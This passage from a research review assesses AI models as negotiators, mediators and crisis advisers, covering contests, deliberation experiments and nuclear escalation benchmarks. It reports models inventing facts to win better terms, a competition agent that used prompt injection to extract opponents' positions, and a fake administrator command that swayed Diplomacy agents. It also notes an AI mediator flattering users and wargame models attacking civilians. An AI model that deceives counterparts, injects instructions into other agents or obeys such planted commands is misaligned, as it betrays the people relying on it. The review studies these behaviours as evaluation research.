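| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without the scaffold, three of the 13 models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. With it, five did significantly better and none did significantly worse. The strongest models gained little, probably because they were already near the maximum. Claude Opus 4.5 scored well below the students without the scaffold, but its average with the scaffold was slightly above theirs.

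These averages cover only runs that ended in a valid agreement, which inflates the scores of models that often failed to reach one. With the scaffold, Grok 3 reached a valid agreement in 15 of its 20 runs. If the other five counted as zero, its score would fall from 0.962 to about 0.72. GPT-5 failed only once in each version, so its score would stay above 0.9. It may also be easier for a model to reach a good deal with a copy of itself than for two students to reach one with each other.

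The models also differed in their arithmetic. When different models negotiated with each other over several issues, GPT-5 correctly reported the value of its own final deal 99.6 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 did so only 5.4 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 also occasionally accepted a deal worth less than its fallback.

### PieArena: claiming value from people and other models

In one contest with people, students sold a small property to GPT-5 and bargained only over the price, with the joint surplus fixed at $200,000. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3 percent of the surplus in the 68 sessions analysed. The scaffold made no statistically significant difference to GPT-5's share.

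However, the students were always the sellers, and the two roles may not have been equally strong. In a similar exercise, models haggled over the price of a home repair, and the researchers' statistical estimate implies that one role would take about 62 percent of the surplus when the negotiators are equally skilled. An advantage of that size could account for GPT-5's whole lead over the students. The researchers could have ruled this out by having half the students buy.

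In a second contest, over a job offer with several issues, the students and GPT-5 swapped roles, unlike in the first. Students captured 53.8 percent of the surplus against GPT-5 with its scaffold, a lead that chance could easily explain. They had just been coached in this kind of bargaining. With 40 sessions, the test could have detected a medium-sized difference but might have missed a small one. This contest is the fairer of the two, and it suggests that GPT-5 with its scaffold bargains roughly as well as trained students.

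Only the job-offer contest bears directly on coordination, because a better bargainer in a pure price negotiation just moves money from one side to the other. A model can also be good at claiming value without being as good at creating it. The plain version of Claude Opus 4.5 created less value when negotiating with a copy of itself than student pairs did. But in exercises with several issues, it took an average of 58.9 percent of the surplus against other models, the highest share of the 13 models. A government that chooses a model by its contest record might get one that wins good terms but misses trades that would benefit both sides.

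### False statements

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the models made false claims to gain an advantage, as people often do when they haggle. The judge, GPT-5, read each transcript alongside both sides' private instructions. It counted invented facts, such as approvals that nobody had given, and false claims about a negotiator's own limits or the rules.

Across three exercises between different models, without the scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro made about 40 false claims per 100 messages. GPT-5.2 made 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 32, GPT-5 made 23 and Grok 4 made 11. The rate often rose when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23 in exercises with several issues to 50 in the price exercise, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 6 to 47. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell instead, from 48 to 24. The researchers suggest that price bargaining leaves little to argue with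 except claims about costs and rival offers that the other side cannot check.

The judge's counts correlated fairly well with those of two human readers, at 0.755, where 1 is perfect. But eight models given the same judging task agreed with one another only modestly. The wide gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 is therefore more trustworthy than the exact order of models with similar rates.

Models that made more false claims than their opponents tended to get slightly better terms. In deals with several issues, a one-standard-deviation increase in this difference was associated with about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. A similar increase in a judge's rating of how suitable the negotiator was for repeat business was associated with 1.8 points less. These are correlations, and negotiators had no reason to protect their reputations in the contest because no later deal depended on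 them.

### Warmth and trickery in the MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so they differed only in their instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other one over a lease, a job and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The scores covered the value an agent claimed, the value it created and how the other side felt about the exchange.

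Agents with warmer prompts, which stressed friendliness and empathy, reached more deals and so earned more points in the lease and job exercises. Warmth helped mainly by preventing talks from collapsing, since warm agents claimed less than cold ones in completed deals. Dominant agents claimed more in completed deals with several issues but created less joint value. The participants wrote the prompts, so warm ones may have differed in other ways, but the pattern matches research on human negotiators.

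The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. It put text in its messages that the opposing models treated as instructions. It then pressed for the terms they had revealed by asking "how am I supposed to do that?", a question borrowed from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4 percent, which kept it from winning the overall prize. The overall winner prepared at length before bargaining and guarded its plans against prompt injection. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7 percent for value claimed and the top 1 percent for value created.

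Duffy and colleagues found a similar weakness in Diplomacy. They made one power the enemy of all the others and told it to win them over. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, and shifted allegiances more than twice as far. Both studies targeted small models, and stronger ones may resist better. Diplomats would still need strong evidence that an AI delegate can resist such tactics before telling it their government's bottom line.

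### From job offers to treaties

Suppose several governments want an agreement on inspecting biological laboratories. In PieArena, each government would receive a private sheet listing how much it values every term. In practice, a government's health, trade and defence ministries may disagree about the value of an inspection, and nobody can say how bad it would be to have no treaty. Much of the work is deciding what the government wants, whereas agents in these contests are given their preferences before they start negotiating.

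One PieArena exercise comes closer because the two sides disagree about the future. An inventor and a firm negotiate a licence for an invention that needs regulatory approval, which the inventor thinks is more likely than the firm does. By their own estimates, both can gain from a small payment now and a large bonus on approval. Treaties can use the same device, for instance by making sanctions relief depend on later inspections. But the apparent gain comes partly from the disagreement, and at least one side's estimate is wrong. A government that discovers after signing that its estimate was wrong may want to leave the treaty.

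Adding parties also makes bargaining harder. Two negotiators have one relationship between them, while 20 governments have 190, and some governments can form blocs or hold out for special terms. The game Diplomacy tests some of this with seven players. But they compete for a single victory, which encourages them to betray allies at the end, whereas a treaty can leave every party better off for decades.

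*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) cites the theory of two-level games, in which a diplomat bargains at once with foreign governments and with domestic groups that can reject the result. A model that found the largest joint surplus could still propose a treaty that a legislature would vote down. Business-school exercises lack this constraint because no one outside the negotiation can reject the deal.

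The exercises also assume that the parties will keep the deal, since the program awards the points once both confirm the terms. A real inspection agreement needs ways to detect cheating and respond to it, and a government caught lying may be trusted less for years. Six rounds of messages between strangers cannot test whether a negotiator would preserve that trust, so the false-claim rates don't predict how the same models would behave in a long relationship. Even papers on newer contests about state policy make limited claims. *TradeWar* (2026), which simulates trade negotiations between AI agents, describes itself as a stylised testbed with no predictive scope.

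Searching for trades once people have stated their priorities is the skill most likely to carry over from the exercises to diplomacy. The best models do this at least as well as trained students, and a delegation could use them to check whether a draft has missed an exchange that would help both sides. Companies already let AI agents renegotiate supplier contracts, a setting much closer to the exercises. Diplomacy still lacks an uplift study with several delegations, in which the negotiators must work out their own priorities and win approval at home. Negotiators using an AI mediator would also have to trust it with priorities they hide from the other side.

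## Experiments with AI mediators

Researchers have tested AI mediators on drafting statements that a group can endorse and on helping two people settle a dispute. AI systems have beaten amateur mediators on some measures of both tasks. No published trial appears to have compared an AI mediator with professional mediators in disputes that ran until the parties settled or gave up.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

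Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants usually worked in groups of five but never spoke to one another. The system dealt with each person separately, as a human mediator does when shuttling between private rooms. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

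1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, trained on people's past preferences, predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the drafts that do best.
4. The members rank those drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to them.
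5. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members also rank.
6. The members choose between the best first draft and the best revision.

The simulated election follows a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members prefer any of three similar drafts to a fourth, and the other two prefer the fourth. If each of the three had a different favourite, the fourth draft would win a count of first choices with two votes, against one for each of the others. Under a rule that compares the drafts in pairs, it would lose to each of the others by three votes to two.

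The system ran on Chinchilla, a fairly small and already dated language model, but it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that the researchers gave instructions but no special training. Deliberate work on this one skill had therefore produced better results than general progress alone.

### Results against human mediators

In each of 75 groups of six, the researchers picked one member at random to act as mediator. These people received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus each time the group liked theirs best. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The AI's lead over these amateurs was modest, but it wrote in seconds and they needed several minutes. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for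 length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The human mediators had no critique round, so this contest compared first drafts only. When the AI revised its statements in response to critiques in the main experiments, people preferred the revision to the first draft 64 to 68 percent of the time. To check that people were not just favouring whatever came last, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements that either used the critiques or ignored them. The statements that used them ranked higher. Human mediators might also have improved their statements if they had received critiques.

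The groups' opinions also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20. After AI mediation, the score rose by about eight points on average. It did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. But in an exploratory analysis, opinions converged similarly in the rounds that the human mediator won, so the effect may come from a good draft and private consultation, whether a person or an AI writes the draft.

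Minorities kept some influence over the statements. They made up 29 percent of the average divided group, and a computer analysis of the wording gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 in the revisions. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony and the system does not check facts, so a group that starts with false beliefs may agree on a false statement.

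### Objections to the Habermas Machine

Critics dispute that this process is deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people deliberate by facing one another's disagreement, and that they learn what others value through the friction that the system removes. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect their opponents more. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the design reduces people's role to writing and rating opinions. An AI model proposed the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Warmer relations between participants probably matter more for two communities that must live with a peace agreement than for a committee that needs an agreed text.

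Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised another objection in a letter to *Science* in May 2025, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. They argued that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it objective. If so, part of its approval rating is due to that trust rather than the quality of its drafting.

Evidence from another setting is mixed. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, researchers told some people that their chat partner was an AI and others that it was human. The AI label made the partner seem about half a standard deviation less neutral. But among people who saw that label, those with more faith in machines' objectivity tended to find the chatbot more neutral and to change their beliefs more. Reputation could therefore help an AI mediator with some people and hurt it with others. Researchers could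 measure the effect by randomly labeling the same group statements "AI" or "human".

The developers have since conceded several of these points. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept that private, text-only mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and suggest that a human facilitator could edit the system's drafts before showing them to a group. They also note that the system assumes people state their views sincerely. A participant who learned how it worked might exaggerate an opinion to pull the statement closer to their own view.

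The developers mainly hope that AI mediators can work with larger groups, since no human mediator can read a thousand opinions and reconcile them in an afternoon. But a system that seeks approval from a huge group may produce short, bland statements, and nobody can easily check whether a summary of a thousand opinions is faithful. The developers propose splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then merging the statements ten at a time. Participants could inspect the text at every level. The published experiments tested groups of up to five people. The developers describe negotiating a shared text between states as a more speculative use.

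### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The closest thing to an international test took place between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with more than 100 peacebuilders from civil society organisations. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held dialogues as three separate groups. About 120 people then took part in a joint one.

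Participants wrote short statements online and voted on some of the others, and software estimated the votes they had not cast. One of the two methods for picking promising statements ranked each by its lowest level of support in any group:

a_min(s) = min over groups G of a(s, G)

Here a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. A statement with 95, 92 and 60 percent support in three groups scores 60, so it loses to one with 85, 84 and 86 percent, which scores 84. This keeps a large group from outvoting a small one. GPT-4 then merged the best statements into a few well-worded ones, and native speakers checked them. Everyone then voted on them without AI involvement.

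All the published statements won at least 84 percent support in every group. Five were demands to world leaders, and each of those won more than 90 percent. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first.

The participants already worked in peacebuilding and had no power to bind a government. Konya and colleagues published only selected results and call the project a case study, not research. It had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the AI contributed. People did some of the hardest work. When Israeli participants named justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 as a red line, others feared that this would forbid any discussion of its causes. The facilitators and representatives of the two sides resolved the problem by distinguishing between justifying the attack, which means claiming it was right, and explaining why it happened.

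### Helping two people settle a dispute

To settle a dispute, two sides must agree despite anger and conflicting interests, and either can walk away. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tests this with a quarrel over a basketball jersey. The buyer claims to have received the wrong jersey, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They can bargain over a refund, the two reviews and apologies.

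The 164 sellers were people recruited online, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each seller had either no mediator, one of 50 novice mediators recruited on the same website, or an AI mediator. For the AI mediator, a small version of GPT-5 decided when to step in and the full version wrote the messages. The novices and the AI had nearly the same instructions, and both could see how much each side cared about each issue.

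| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

Chance could easily produce these differences (p = 0.53). An experiment would need roughly 340 disputes per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap as large as the one between the AI and the novices. The novices did no better than having no mediator, so they are a very low baseline.

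The AI mediator did better than the novices at calming the sellers. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions in each message, and the combined share of anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. The novices' messages had no significant effect, and the sellers' emotions did not change significantly in unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in. GPT-4.1's ratings are a rough measure, because they correlated moderately with people's ratings for anger (0.58) but barely for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

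Hale and Gratch also looked at joint gains, which resemble the joint surplus in the negotiation contests. Each side has 100 points spread across the issues according to its priorities, and it scores the points for what it obtains, or zero if the talks fail. There is more room for trades when the two sides' priorities differ more, so the researchers calculated trading potential as one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of points. The buyer always put 57 points on the refund. If the seller put 60 points on the refund, 20 on removing the buyer's review and 10 on each other issue, the trading potential would be only 0.01. If the seller instead put 80 on removing the review, 10 on the refund and 5 on each other issue, it would be 0.64, because exchanging a refund for a deleted review would suit both sides.

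The AI's advantage over the novices in joint gains grew with this potential, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). A real effect is plausible because the AI proposed a trade at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the novices. For example, the AI might suggest a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, whereas a novice might only say that both sides would have to compromise.

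### Learning what people want

Real mediators often learn each side's priorities in private conversations before the parties meet, but many skip this step for lack of time. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a system built on GPT-4o that holds these conversations. One module talks to the party, another estimates the party's preferences and attitudes, a third checks each reply before the party sees it, and a fourth writes a report for a human mediator.

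In the first experiment, 38 students prepared for an imaginary dispute with two roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Each student talked to a mediator for eight to ten minutes, 20 to the AI and 18 to a human. The root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives large errors more weight, was 0.61 for the AI's estimates and 0.95 for the human mediators'. Afterward, students in both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident that everyone could benefit.

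The AI also flattered people, affirming what they said in 36.6 percent of its messages, about twice the human rate. On average, students who talked to it came to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a person came to rate them as less so. This is a bad sign, because people who care more about every issue have less to trade. In a second experiment, with 22 students, new instructions cut the share of affirming messages to 16.8 percent, but the rise in trust was no longer statistically significant.

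Bergen and Kraus call their human mediators professionals but, in describing the experiment, don't say how many there were or what qualifications they had. The students never went on to negotiate, so the study cannot show whether the AI's more accurate estimates would have led to better deals.

### Simulated parties

Experiments with more parties or different cultures mostly replace the people with AI. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated the mediation of 330 real Chinese civil disputes, each with two to six parties, with language models playing every role. Legal experts compared the simulations with human versions of 20 disputes and rated the two as tied on most aspects. This supports using the simulations for research, but because simulated disputants have nothing to lose, it does not show that an AI mediator could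 move six angry people towards a deal.

AI mediators may be poor at judging when to step in. *CC-Mediation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models AI-written conversations between people from different countries and asked at which turn a mediator should intervene. The models chose the right turn between 11 and 36 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. They tended to pick certain positions in the conversation regardless of what the people were saying. All six models were old by 2026. Three of them exceeded 91 percent after training on similar conversations, though they may partly have learned to spot the artificial way the researchers had inserted each conflict.

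### What a stronger trial would need

A comparison with novices cannot show whether AI mediators are good enough to be useful, because few people would hire an untrained stranger to settle a serious dispute. A study could test this by randomly assigning similar disputes to an AI, an experienced professional, or a professional with AI help. The last group is the most relevant to current practice because most AI mediation tools assist trained mediators, according to the Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*. Professionals might be easier to match than expected, as professional negotiators were when researchers compared them with trained students, but researchers cannot assume this.

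Role-play leaves out the history that makes disputes hard. The jersey sellers had never met the buyer, and when they restated their priorities afterwards, the new list correlated only moderately with the old one (0.58). People in a real dispute may hold their positions more firmly, and a calm message from a machine may annoy them. Researchers could recruit both sides of real small disputes, such as those between landlords and tenants or customers and online shops. They would need everyone's consent and should let either side switch to a human mediator at any time. They could also check months later whether the parties had kept the agreement.

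Participants in these experiments had little reason to mislead the mediator because the stakes were low. A seller in the jersey dispute could earn at most $3 extra, and the Habermas Machine's statements committed nobody to anything. Someone who could lose a home or a business has reason to hide their limits from the mediator or lie about them. A better trial would make the settlement binding, or pay enough for the outcome to matter, and the mediator would have to learn each side's priorities from what that side chose to tell it.

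Researchers cannot randomly assign mediators to wars, but they could test them in a negotiation exercise. Diplomacy still lacks an exercise with several delegations, and one could also be used to compare AI and human mediators. Some groups of practising diplomats would negotiate a treaty with the help of an AI mediator, and others would negotiate the same treaty with the help of an experienced human one.

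## Crisis simulations and tests of strategic judgement

Tests of AI models in simulated crises have recorded what the models choose but have not established whether they chose well. Researchers can check a forecast against events, add up the value of a deal or count the disputes that end in a settlement, but they have no comparable way to score advice on whether a government should answer a blockade with force, sanctions or talks. The tests that do score judgement come from other fields, mainly AI research and office work. In those tests, the best model has outperformed experts at choosing experiments, but the leading models still fall short of an ordinary professional standard on less clearly defined tasks.

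### Wargames between AI agents

Much of the later work responds to a wargame that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. In each simulation, one language model played eight countries, each with its own history and aims, for 14 simulated days. Every day the countries chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model then updated the state of the world. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in scenarios that began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. They scored actions for escalation, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike. All the models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model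 not trained on human ratings of its answers.

Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play a longer game in which two models lead rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assess the situation and predict the other's next move. Each then announces an intention and privately chooses an action, which may differ from what it announced. Both actions take effect at the same time. The 30 options range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a random accident replaces a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knows about it.

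The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Payne ranks a threat of all-out attack above tactical use, so these figures may include games in which a model only made threats. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something.

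Which model won depended largely on whether the game had a deadline. Against the other two models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight with a deadline. Wins may therefore not measure general strategic skill. They also include two deadline games decided by a nuclear strike on the final turn, an outcome few governments would consider a success. The number of games is small, and Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the results.

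The models' predictions of each other's moves are closer to a measure of skill, because they can be checked against the moves actually made. On a scale with a maximum of 1,000, Claude's predictions in open-ended games were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Some errors were still disastrous. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini. Comparing the predictions with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move, would help show how much skill the accurate ones required.

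Wargames can also test whether players obey rules that should constrain them. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts and counted breaches of the law of war. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked civilian targets. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. These counts measure how lawfully the models acted but not whether their plans would succeed.

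### Comparisons with human players

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave national-security experts and language models a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was presented. The models also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. The experts are a limited baseline because their choices show what trained people do in such a crisis, which may not be the best course. If the experts tend to be too cautious, a model that matched them would also be too cautious.

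*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) used four training exercises that groups of students had played at American universities. The exercises dealt with the Middle East, the Arctic, tensions over Taiwan and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a menu of three to six options. Six models received the same briefings and menus.

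The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent of the time in the second. Random choices would match the students' on 17 to 33 percent of decisions, depending on the number of options, so the second-round agreement may be little better than guessing.

The second-round drop in agreement is weak evidence that models lose track of a crisis as it develops. The students heard the first round's results before choosing again, whereas under the published prompt, a model gives both rounds' decisions in a single answer. The wildfire exercise had the highest agreement but only one round, so it is missing from the second-round figures. Solopova and colleagues caution that agreement measures similarity to the students, not the quality of the strategy.

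### Two multiple-choice benchmarks

Wargames are slow to run and hard to repeat for every new model. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI used multiple-choice questions instead. Their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) has 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, which they expanded into 66,473 questions by swapping the countries involved.

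Of the seven models tested, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less forceful action to Russia and China than to the United States and Britain. Jensen and colleagues state that the benchmark has no ground truth, meaning no correct answers to grade against.

Much the same team published a more specialised test in August 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios on nuclear policy. In 76 of them, the model advises a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate a crisis. The others cover arms-control agreements, how strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons, with 25 scenarios on each. The researchers posed each scenario with different countries in the decision-maker's role.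 They also posed the escalation scenarios with and without sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new random order every time, for about 380,000 responses.

The escalation menu has five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and the Chinese model GLM most often, in 23 percent. Almost all of these choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers.

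Models that were restrained in a crisis were not always cooperative elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that escalated least forcefully, but it declined arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" in 58 percent of answers and nuclear use in 1.9 percent, both the highest rates of any model. Every model answered no at least 99 percent of the time when asked whether to seek nuclear weapons, so answers to those questions barely differed between models.

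Changing the country the models advised had a larger effect than adding the alarming sentences. The models chose nuclear options in about 10 percent of answers when advising the United States and 31 percent when advising North Korea. The added sentences raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models. Most models were least likely to choose nuclear options for the United States, although the 2025 benchmark had found models more forceful when advising it. The two tests used different models and sets of options, so both results can be right, but neither supports a general claim about which countries AI favours.

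Different advice for different countries may reflect differences in their nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues closely read a smaller sample of answers, and a quarter of those advising China mentioned that policy.

### Asking the same question five times

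The nuclear benchmark also shows how often a model contradicts itself. For each escalation prompt, the researchers compared the five answers.

| Model | Prompts with five identical answers | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
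| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The overall figure of 43 percent makes the models look less consistent than they are. If a model picks its most common option with probability p each time, independently of its earlier answers, it picks that option all five times with probability p⁵. For p = 0.85 this is 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44, so a model that picks one option 85 percent of the time will pick it all five times on only about 44 percent of prompts. By the same formula, Gemini's 72 percent corresponds to picking the most common option about 94 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's 25 percent to about 76 percent.

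The models' consistency varies from prompt to prompt. With p = 0.85 on every prompt, a model would give exactly four matching answers with probability 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 ≈ 0.39, and therefore at least four on about 83 percent of prompts. The benchmark's figure is 67 percent. A better fit is a mixture in which models always give the same answer on a third of prompts and give their most common answer 68 percent of the time on the rest. All five answers would then match on 43 percent of prompts, and at least four would match on about two thirds. This suggests that models probably give a consistent answer on many prompts and vary between options on many others. Differences between the eight models account for some of this variation.

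Inconsistent answers are most serious when one of them is nuclear. About 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. Two officials could type the same question and only one might be advised to threaten a nuclear strike. Asking five times and taking the most common answer would remove much of this variation, but it would not make the advice good, because Gemini was the most consistent model and still chose nuclear use most often. The benchmark has no human answers, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more consistent.

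### Why these tests record tendencies and not skill

A standard way to define a good decision is by its expected value. For an action a, this is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) u(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and u(o) is how much the decision-maker values it. To mark a recommendation wrong, a tester would have to know that another option had a higher V. But each crisis happens once, and history shows one outcome of the one action that the government took. Nobody can observe what would have followed if President Kennedy had bombed the missile sites in Cuba in 1962 instead of blockading the island.

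The outcome is also a poor guide to the quality of the decision, because it depends partly on chance. Suppose one adviser's recommendations work 80 percent of the time and another's 60 percent. A tester would need to see each adviser handle about 80 comparable crises to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. No government faces that many similar crises, and the results of some decisions take decades to appear.

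Experts often disagree, which makes it hard to settle the correct answers by vote. They may give different probabilities, or agree on the probabilities but differ over how much risk to accept for the sake of an ally. Jensen and colleagues did not collect a human baseline, partly because they would have needed answers from a wide range of people.

The AI company Anthropic had a similar problem with TASTE, a test in which models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Although its researchers looked for cases on which people agreed, they estimate that human researchers agree with the test's 92 answers only 77 percent of the time. Choosing such cases makes the answer key more reliable, but a foreign policy test built this way would leave out many of the disputed decisions on which a government most needs advice.

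Fixed menus leave out other good answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on conditions, such as the other side doing the same, but the original menu offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". Treaties consist largely of such conditions, so the arms-control questions omitted the kind of answer that matters most for coordination.

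The wording of the prompt also affects models' answers. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), Adl and Williams had eight models play 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its normal rate. They used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each model gives to material gain, fairness, norms and keeping commitments, but because framing changes the choices so much, these estimates partly reflect the prompt.

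Past crises have known outcomes, but models have been trained on historians' accounts of them. A model that advises a blockade of Cuba may be recalling Kennedy's decision, in which case its answer would be little evidence of how it would handle a new crisis. Changing the names and dates helps only if the model fails to recognise the case. The nuclear benchmark omits details that would tie its scenarios to particular events, but the scenarios come from published scholarship that the models may have seen. The full set is also public, so future models could be trained on it. The 2025 team withheld its complete dataset for this reason.

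### Reducing escalation with instructions

Elbaum and Panter argue that the alarm over escalating models is premature, because users can reduce escalation with simple changes. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with Mistral-7B, a small open model that they expected to escalate readily. They first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. In a separate test, they had the model write down its thoughts about ways to de-escalate before it acted. This cut the average score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Adding a summary of research on escalation to the prompt cut the score by only 8 percent.

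These results come from ten runs per setting with one weak model, but they are reasonable evidence against treating the earlier scores as fixed properties of AI. A ministry would not use a model with careless instructions and default settings. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but more slowly.

The result also makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of judgement. Because an instruction of fewer than 50 words can more than halve the score, it depends on the user's instructions as well as on the model. Less escalation is also not always better. A country that gave up its territory without a fight, for example, might score very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the wargame has no way to measure whether the countries achieved their aims.

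### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

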